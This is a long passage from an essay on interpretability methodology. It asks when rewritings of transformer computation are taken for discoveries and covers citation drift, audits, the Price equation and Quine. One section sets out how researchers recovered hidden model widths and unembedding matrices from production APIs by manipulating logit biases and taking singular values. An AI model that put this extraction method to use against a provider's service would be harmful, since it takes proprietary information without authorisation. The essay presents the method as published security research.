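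In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the autoencoder's top features. The sets before and after had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical. GPT-2's own next-token prediction also changed for 21% of these edits, so the autoencoder may not be the cause. Special training lowered the guaranteed limit on the autoencoder's error by about 90% at one layer, yet Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would remain.

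The rules for comparing explanations can also make them appear to agree. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then extracted the components that each model needed. A normal model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero seemed to rely on many of the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them were counted in the top ten. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to a random baseline.

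In the extreme case where all 1,024 heads in each model tied and the rule always took the first ten, two unrelated models would share all ten. If the ten were chosen at random, the two models would share about 0.1 heads on average.

Sheng and Fu also tested whether specific components combine rules in a proof. The circuits extracted for proofs that combine two rules contained components absent from the circuits for either rule alone. If those components do the combining, removing them should lower accuracy on two-rule proofs but not on single-rule proofs. In a sparse model that had undergone reinforcement learning, removing them lowered accuracy on the two-rule proofs and left it largely intact on the single-rule ones.

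## How often reframings are taken for discoveries, and what a reframing is worth

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often researchers mistake a rewriting of a transformer's computation for a discovery about trained models. Controls can show that a particular result owes more to the architecture or the input text than to learning, but not how common such mistakes are. The nearest evidence comes from audits of related faults in machine-learning papers, and from cases where both a claim and its correction have known dates.

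### Audits of related faults

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe four bad habits. Researchers present speculation as explanation, credit a new architecture with gains that came from careful tuning, use mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and choose technical terms with misleading everyday meanings. Several of these habits are easy to fall into when presenting a reframing, because its correct derivation makes the claims presented with it more convincing.

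One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples is batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. The 2015 paper that introduced it attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of a layer's inputs during training. Lipton and Steinhardt object that the paper never defines the shift precisely enough to test the explanation, and that later work repeated it as fact. They chose their examples to illustrate the habits, so they don't estimate how common each habit is.

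Some audits have measured other problems in published research, though not how often reframings are taken for discoveries. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation algorithms from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that each introduced a way of explaining an AI model's behaviour. A third evaluated their method only by showing examples.

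We can't calculate from either figure how often reframings are taken for discoveries, because a paper with no baseline may still be right, and readers may over-interpret a paper with excellent experiments. But many of these papers left out the kind of check that would expose a reframing, such as an untrained control, so it would be surprising if the mistake were rare.

### How long corrections take

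*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested the covariate-shift explanation by adding random noise after the normalisation, which made the distributions shift more. The networks with added noise still trained about as well as those without it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Replacing the trained weights with random ones hardly changed the pictures produced by one of these methods, guided backpropagation.

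The table adds two claims about transformers that earlier sections examined.

| Claim | First stated | Contrary test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation works by reducing covariate shift | 2015 | 2018 | About 3 years |
| Guided backpropagation shows what a trained network looks for | 2014 | 2018 | Almost 4 years |
| The residual stream has no privileged basis | 2021 | 2023 | About 15 months |
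| In-context learning in language models is implicit finetuning | 2022 | 2023 | Almost a year |

Four cases are too few for an average, and the selection makes the delays look short because the table leaves out claims that nobody has tested, however long they have been in circulation. The date of a contrary test can also mislead readers about what researchers could have known. For example, Kovaleva and colleagues had reported special coordinates in BERT and GPT-2 several months before Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

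A correction does not always stop a claim from spreading. The 2016 paper on residual networks acknowledges that they are not strict ensembles, but Ferrando and colleagues called them ensembles without qualification in 2024.

Researchers sometimes correct themselves. In an early version of "Learning without training", which first appeared in July 2025, Dherin and colleagues derive the gradient-descent form of their weight changes but do not yet note that any sequence of matrices has this form. They also treat the form as informative. When the changes shrink towards zero as the prompt gets longer, they say one would expect this from "a converging gradient descent dynamics". But the same algebra would give a loss for each step even if the changes had grown.

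The abstract of that version says the mechanism "may be the reason why" language models can learn in context. A later version adds the remark about algebra and claims only that the mechanism may help explain in-context learning. Other researchers could have read and cited the paper before these changes.

It can be hard to judge how a paper was received. In a December 2025 follow-up, Innocenti and Achour write that "it has been shown" that a simplified transformer block "can be seen as" updating its weights. This is literally correct, since "can be seen as" fairly describes a reframing. But they also contrast the result with "previous theories" of in-context learning, which suggests that it is a theory of the same kind.

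### From "can" to "channels"

A hedge can also disappear gradually, without any paper misquoting another. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that heads "can" write to disjoint subspaces. A year later, *Toy Models of Superposition* argued that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference. In 2026, Wang's introduction compared the residual stream to a radio band that "accommodates millions of nearly interference-free channels of communication simultaneously", and added that each component transmits and receives in its own subspaces.

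Wang's sentence cites no source. An earlier sentence in the same introduction, about millions of channels, cites the superposition paper rather than the 2021 framework. "Accommodates" could refer to capacity, in which case the sentence keeps part of the hedge. "Simultaneously" is harder to defend, because the channels are nearly free of interference only if almost all of them are inactive at any moment. If a million signals of strength 1 were active along random directions in GPT-2 small, the interference, by the formula given earlier for overlapping features, would be √(1,000,000/768), or about 36 times the strength of any one signal. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 16 times.

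The radio comparison is more optimistic than the view Elhage and colleagues took in their 2021 paper. They call the residual stream a bottleneck and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one, and just as many neurons in later layers have yet to read from it.

Wang's measurements also fit the introduction poorly, since in nearly every model most pairs of heads overlap more than expected by chance for K- and Q-composition. Wang hedges elsewhere by explaining that the map shows the channels "the weights permit", but the unhedged version is in the introduction, which more people are likely to read than the statistical sections.

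Medical research has a well-documented case of the same process. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about a protein's role in a muscle disease through 242 papers and the 675 citations among them. Some papers cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact, and papers that weakened the belief received few citations. The process isn't specific to medicine, and interpretability researchers could trace claims through their own literature in the same way.

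### A count that would answer the question

A simple version would test one claim, that attention heads communicate through separate subspaces without interfering. Researchers would draw a random sample of papers that cite the 2021 framework and sort each paper by how it treats the claim:

- It asserts the claim as a fact about trained models.
- It hedges, for instance by saying that heads can use separate subspaces.
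- It tests the claim.
- It cites the framework for something else.

If 20 of 100 papers asserted the claim, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 13% to 29%. With 80 of 400, it would be about 16% to 24%. The choice of denominator matters more than the sample size. If 60 of the 100 papers never mentioned the claim, the 20 that asserted it would be half of the 40 that mentioned it, with an interval of about 35% to 65%.

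Coders would need firm rules, because much of the usual wording is ambiguous. "Heads read from and write to subspaces" is true of any weights, so it should not count as an assertion, though "Heads use their own subspaces" probably should. If 20 of 100 papers assert the claim and the coders misclassify one paper in ten in each direction, they would find 18 of the 20 and wrongly add 8 of the other 80, for a total of 26. Two people should therefore code every paper independently and report how often they disagree. They should also code individual sentences, because a paper such as Wang's asserts the claim in one place and tests it in another.

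The count needs a control, such as the framework's ordinary measurement that most heads in one small model copy tokens. If later papers overstate that result as often as they mistake reframings for discoveries, for example by applying it to all transformers, the cause is careless citation and has little to do with reframings. Sampling 100 papers for each claim would barely detect a moderate difference. If the rates were 20% and 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 20 percentage points. With 400 papers for each claim, it would run from about 5 to 15.

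The sentence containing Wang's radio comparison has no citation, so sampling by citation would find it only because Wang cites the framework elsewhere. Searching for phrases such as "communication channel" and "separate subspaces" would find more of these cases. The result would still cover only one claim, and other reframings, such as MLP layers as memories, might be taken for discoveries more or less often.

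### What a rewriting can do

A reframing that adds no fact about trained models can still be useful. Elhage and colleagues point out that a computation has many equivalent descriptions, and that the most efficient one for a computer is unlikely to be the easiest for a person to understand. Splitting an attention layer into a sum over heads is one such reframing.

An identity can also show which quantities are meaningful. For example, researchers can tell without an experiment that single coordinates of a head's keys are not meaningful, because of the rotation symmetry inside the head.

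Other identities rule out explanations. In a one-layer attention-only model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position. An induction head has to recognise positions by the token that came before them, so no head in such a model can be an induction head, whatever its weights. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that their small models developed induction heads only with two or more attention layers.

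We can predict what a model will learn by combining an identity with an assumption about training. For example, a transformer with no layers computes its logits as W_U W_E t, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. If training succeeds, W_U W_E should approximate the log probability of each next token given the current one. The unembedding therefore should not be the inverse of the embedding, even though the names suggest that it is. If it were, the current token would get the highest logit, and the model would always predict that token again.

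Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations compress what they explain by exploiting regularities in it. This is a reason not to treat a rewriting as an explanation in itself, because most expansions of a transformer make its description longer. Writing out the virtual weights of the tiny language model described earlier, for example, makes the description about 114 times longer. The rewriting begins to help once measurements show that most of the terms can be dropped, and which ones can be dropped depends on the weights.

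### Reading a model's width from its outputs

Researchers have used an identity about the unembedding to learn facts about commercial models that their developers had kept secret. In GPT-2 small, every list of 50,257 logits is the unembedding matrix multiplied by a vector of 768 numbers. All the lists the model can produce therefore lie in a space of at most 768 dimensions, whatever the prompts or weights.

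For example, suppose a model has a stream of width 1 and three tokens with unembedding weights 2, 1 and −1. If the final value of the stream is 3 for one prompt and −1 for another, the logits are (6, 3, −3) and (−2, −1, 1). The second list is the first multiplied by −1/3, so someone who sees only the outputs can infer that the stream has one dimension. The second token can also never have the highest logit, because the first token's logit is higher when the stream's value is positive and the third token's is higher when the value is negative.

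For a larger model, an outsider collects the logits for more prompts than the stream has dimensions, puts them in a matrix, and calculates its singular values, which measure how much the matrix varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values drop almost to zero after the last dimension the model uses, leaving only rounding error. If the service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, an unknown constant has been subtracted from each list, which adds at most one dimension.

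Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The companies' interfaces did not return all the logits, but some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise the logits of chosen tokens. By raising the logits of different tokens in turn, the researchers could reconstruct the full list. They found that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and they recovered each model's unembedding matrix for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), working independently, estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

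The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered each unembedding matrix only up to an unknown change of axes, because multiplying that matrix by an invertible matrix and the final residual stream by its inverse leaves the logits unchanged.

The method makes the empirical assumption that a model uses nearly all the dimensions of its stream, as trained models evidently do. The identity gives only an upper limit on the number of dimensions, so a model that left part of its stream unused would look narrower than it is. The method also assumes that the unembedding is the last step. Google's Gemma 2 models then pass the logits through a function that limits their size, so the bound applies only after reversing that function. The result doesn't show what any of these models learned, but it is a clear case of an identity predicting a measurement on a system whose design the researchers did not know.

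### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have argued for two decades about an equation with a similar status. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait, such as height, changes from one generation to the next. Let z be a parent's trait, w its number of offspring, and Δz the difference between the average trait of its offspring and its own. With a bar for an average over all parents except in Δz̄, the change in the population's average trait, the equation is

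w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here E is an average and Cov is the covariance, E(wz) − w̄ z̄. The new average trait is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, which counts each parent once for every offspring. Subtracting the old average and multiplying by w̄ gives the equation. These steps use no facts about genetics, so the equation holds for any population and even for made-up numbers.

If two parents with trait values of 1 and 3 have one and three offspring respectively, and the offspring resemble their parents exactly, the average trait value rises from 2 to (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5. The covariance between trait value and number of offspring is 5 − 4 = 1, and dividing it by the average number of offspring, 2, gives the same rise of 0.5.

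Biologists usually call the covariance term natural selection and the other term transmission. But the example does not specify why the second parent had more offspring. The covariance is 1 whether its trait helped it find food or it lived in a richer valley. Direct logit attribution has the same limitation, since it can give identical terms for two networks that respond very differently when someone removes a component.

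In *On the use of the Price equation* (2005), the economist Matthijs van Veelen argued that the Price equation, being an identity, cannot by itself produce results about evolution. Predictions require a model with assumptions about how traits affect reproduction. He also objected to the equation's statistical vocabulary, because a covariance normally describes a probability distribution or is estimated from a sample, whereas Price's term is arithmetic on a list of numbers.

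Defenders of the Price equation accept the algebra but disagree with critics about what the equation is for. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, calls it a mathematical equivalence and attributes the controversy to a tension between abstract and concrete analysis. In *Price's equation made clear* (2020), Gardner argues that it is mainly valuable as a general theory of selection rather than as a way of predicting change. For instance, biologists can separate selection between groups from selection within them by applying the equation again inside its own last term. Path expansion organises a transformer's computation in a comparable way.

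Van Veelen sharpens the objection in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) by deriving a family of Price-like equations, one for each possible model of how traits affect reproduction. All of them are algebraic identities, so choosing the one whose terms have a useful interpretation requires evidence about how fitness depends on the trait.

Each side seems right about the question it is answering. The equation is a good accounting system, and it has helped biologists compare theories that use different vocabularies. Van Veelen is right that naming a term in the equation does not make it a cause. The same applies when researchers call a transformer's value vectors "meta-gradients".

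### Quine's objection to a sharp line

The distinction between identities and empirical claims resembles an older one in philosophy, between statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. W. V. O. Quine attacked the older distinction in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that attempts to define truth by meaning are circular, because they rely on notions such as synonymy that need defining just as much. He also argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, we can choose which belief to give up, and in principle we could give up even a law of logic.

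The objection has some force here. If a model's layer outputs fail to add up to its final residual stream, researchers will blame a bug, rounding or a mistaken description of the architecture rather than reject the identity. The identity therefore looks like a statement they have decided not to let evidence refute.

One reply to Quine is that people write down a transformer's architecture before they train it. He made an exception for terms introduced purely as abbreviations, because an explicit convention gives them their meaning. "The residual stream of GPT-2" is close to such a term. Its definition is a short program, and the sum follows from that program by algebra. Whether a given file on a given computer runs the program correctly is an empirical question. When the numbers disagree, a researcher gives up the belief that the file runs the program correctly.

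Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as a natural science of artificial, formal objects. In their account, physicists use mathematics to describe what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have all the mathematics and use observation to understand it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the weights among the things we know in advance. This creates a difficulty, because once the weights are fixed, the composition score of two heads in GPT-2 small follows from the specification just as strictly as the residual sum does, and could in principle be calculated by hand.

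Whether a claim is architectural or empirical depends on whether it covers every setting of the weights or only the one that training produced. This can't be the same as the distinction between mathematics and experience. No one knows a short way to derive the trained weights from the architecture, the data and the training method, so we have to run the training and examine the result.

Quine's objection is strongest when researchers describe a model in ordinary words. The program that defines GPT-2 contains no "channels", "memories" or "communication". A researcher who says that heads communicate through the residual stream may mean only that later heads multiply a vector to which earlier heads have added. The researcher may also mean that the earlier heads' output carries information the later heads use. No convention settles which meaning applies, so readers can't tell whether the claim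 needs evidence unless the researcher first defines "communicate".

### What a theory of deep learning would require

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues predict a theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the branches of physics. They set out seven criteria for it that can also be used to judge the principles of interpretability: they want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A fundamental theory starts from the basic description of training, and a humble one states where it stops working. A comprehensive theory would cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one account.

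They break a deep learning system into four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule, which includes the random starting weights. All four can be inspected, so they see complexity, rather than hidden information, as the obstacle to a theory. Architectural identities can't form such a theory alone because they use only the architecture. The table applies these four ingredients to principles from earlier sections.

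| Principle | Ingredients in the argument | Result that could have contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs | Architecture | None |
| Logits span at most as many dimensions as the stream | Architecture | More dimensions in a model of known width |
| A layer of linear attention learns a gradient step on regression | All four | Trained predictions that differ from one gradient step |
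| Adam makes some axes of the stream special | Architecture, learning rule | Equally special axes under plain gradient descent |
| Rarely active features share dimensions | Architecture, data, task | Toy models that store no more features as they become rarer |
| Heads use separate channels | None | Most composition scores at or above chance |

The residual sum is fundamental and mathematical, and researchers know exactly which designs break it. But Simon and colleagues want predictions that repeatable measurements support, and measuring the sum can only check the code. The bound on the logits meets this standard better, because it lets researchers work out the width of a model without seeing its internals. It also has a practical use, though that use is to uncover what companies keep secret.

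The gradient-step result comes close to what Simon and colleagues call a solvable setting, a case simple enough for mathematics to describe fully. Physicists use the pendulum this way, to build intuition for systems they cannot solve. The calculation for superposition, with two features and one dimension, is another such case. Neither result can be applied to language models without further evidence, and both assume data much simpler than text. Simon and colleagues accept such assumptions temporarily but want the theory to explain them eventually.

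The claim about separate channels is predictive in the weak sense that it can be tested. It does not follow from the four ingredients, and the tests went against it for queries and keys in most models. A theory of the kind Simon and colleagues describe would have to explain why training pushes pairs of heads apart for V-composition but brings many of them together for Q- and K-composition.

None of the principles is comprehensive. The result about Adam comes closest, because it connects Adam's rule for updating each weight to a property of the activations that several groups have measured.
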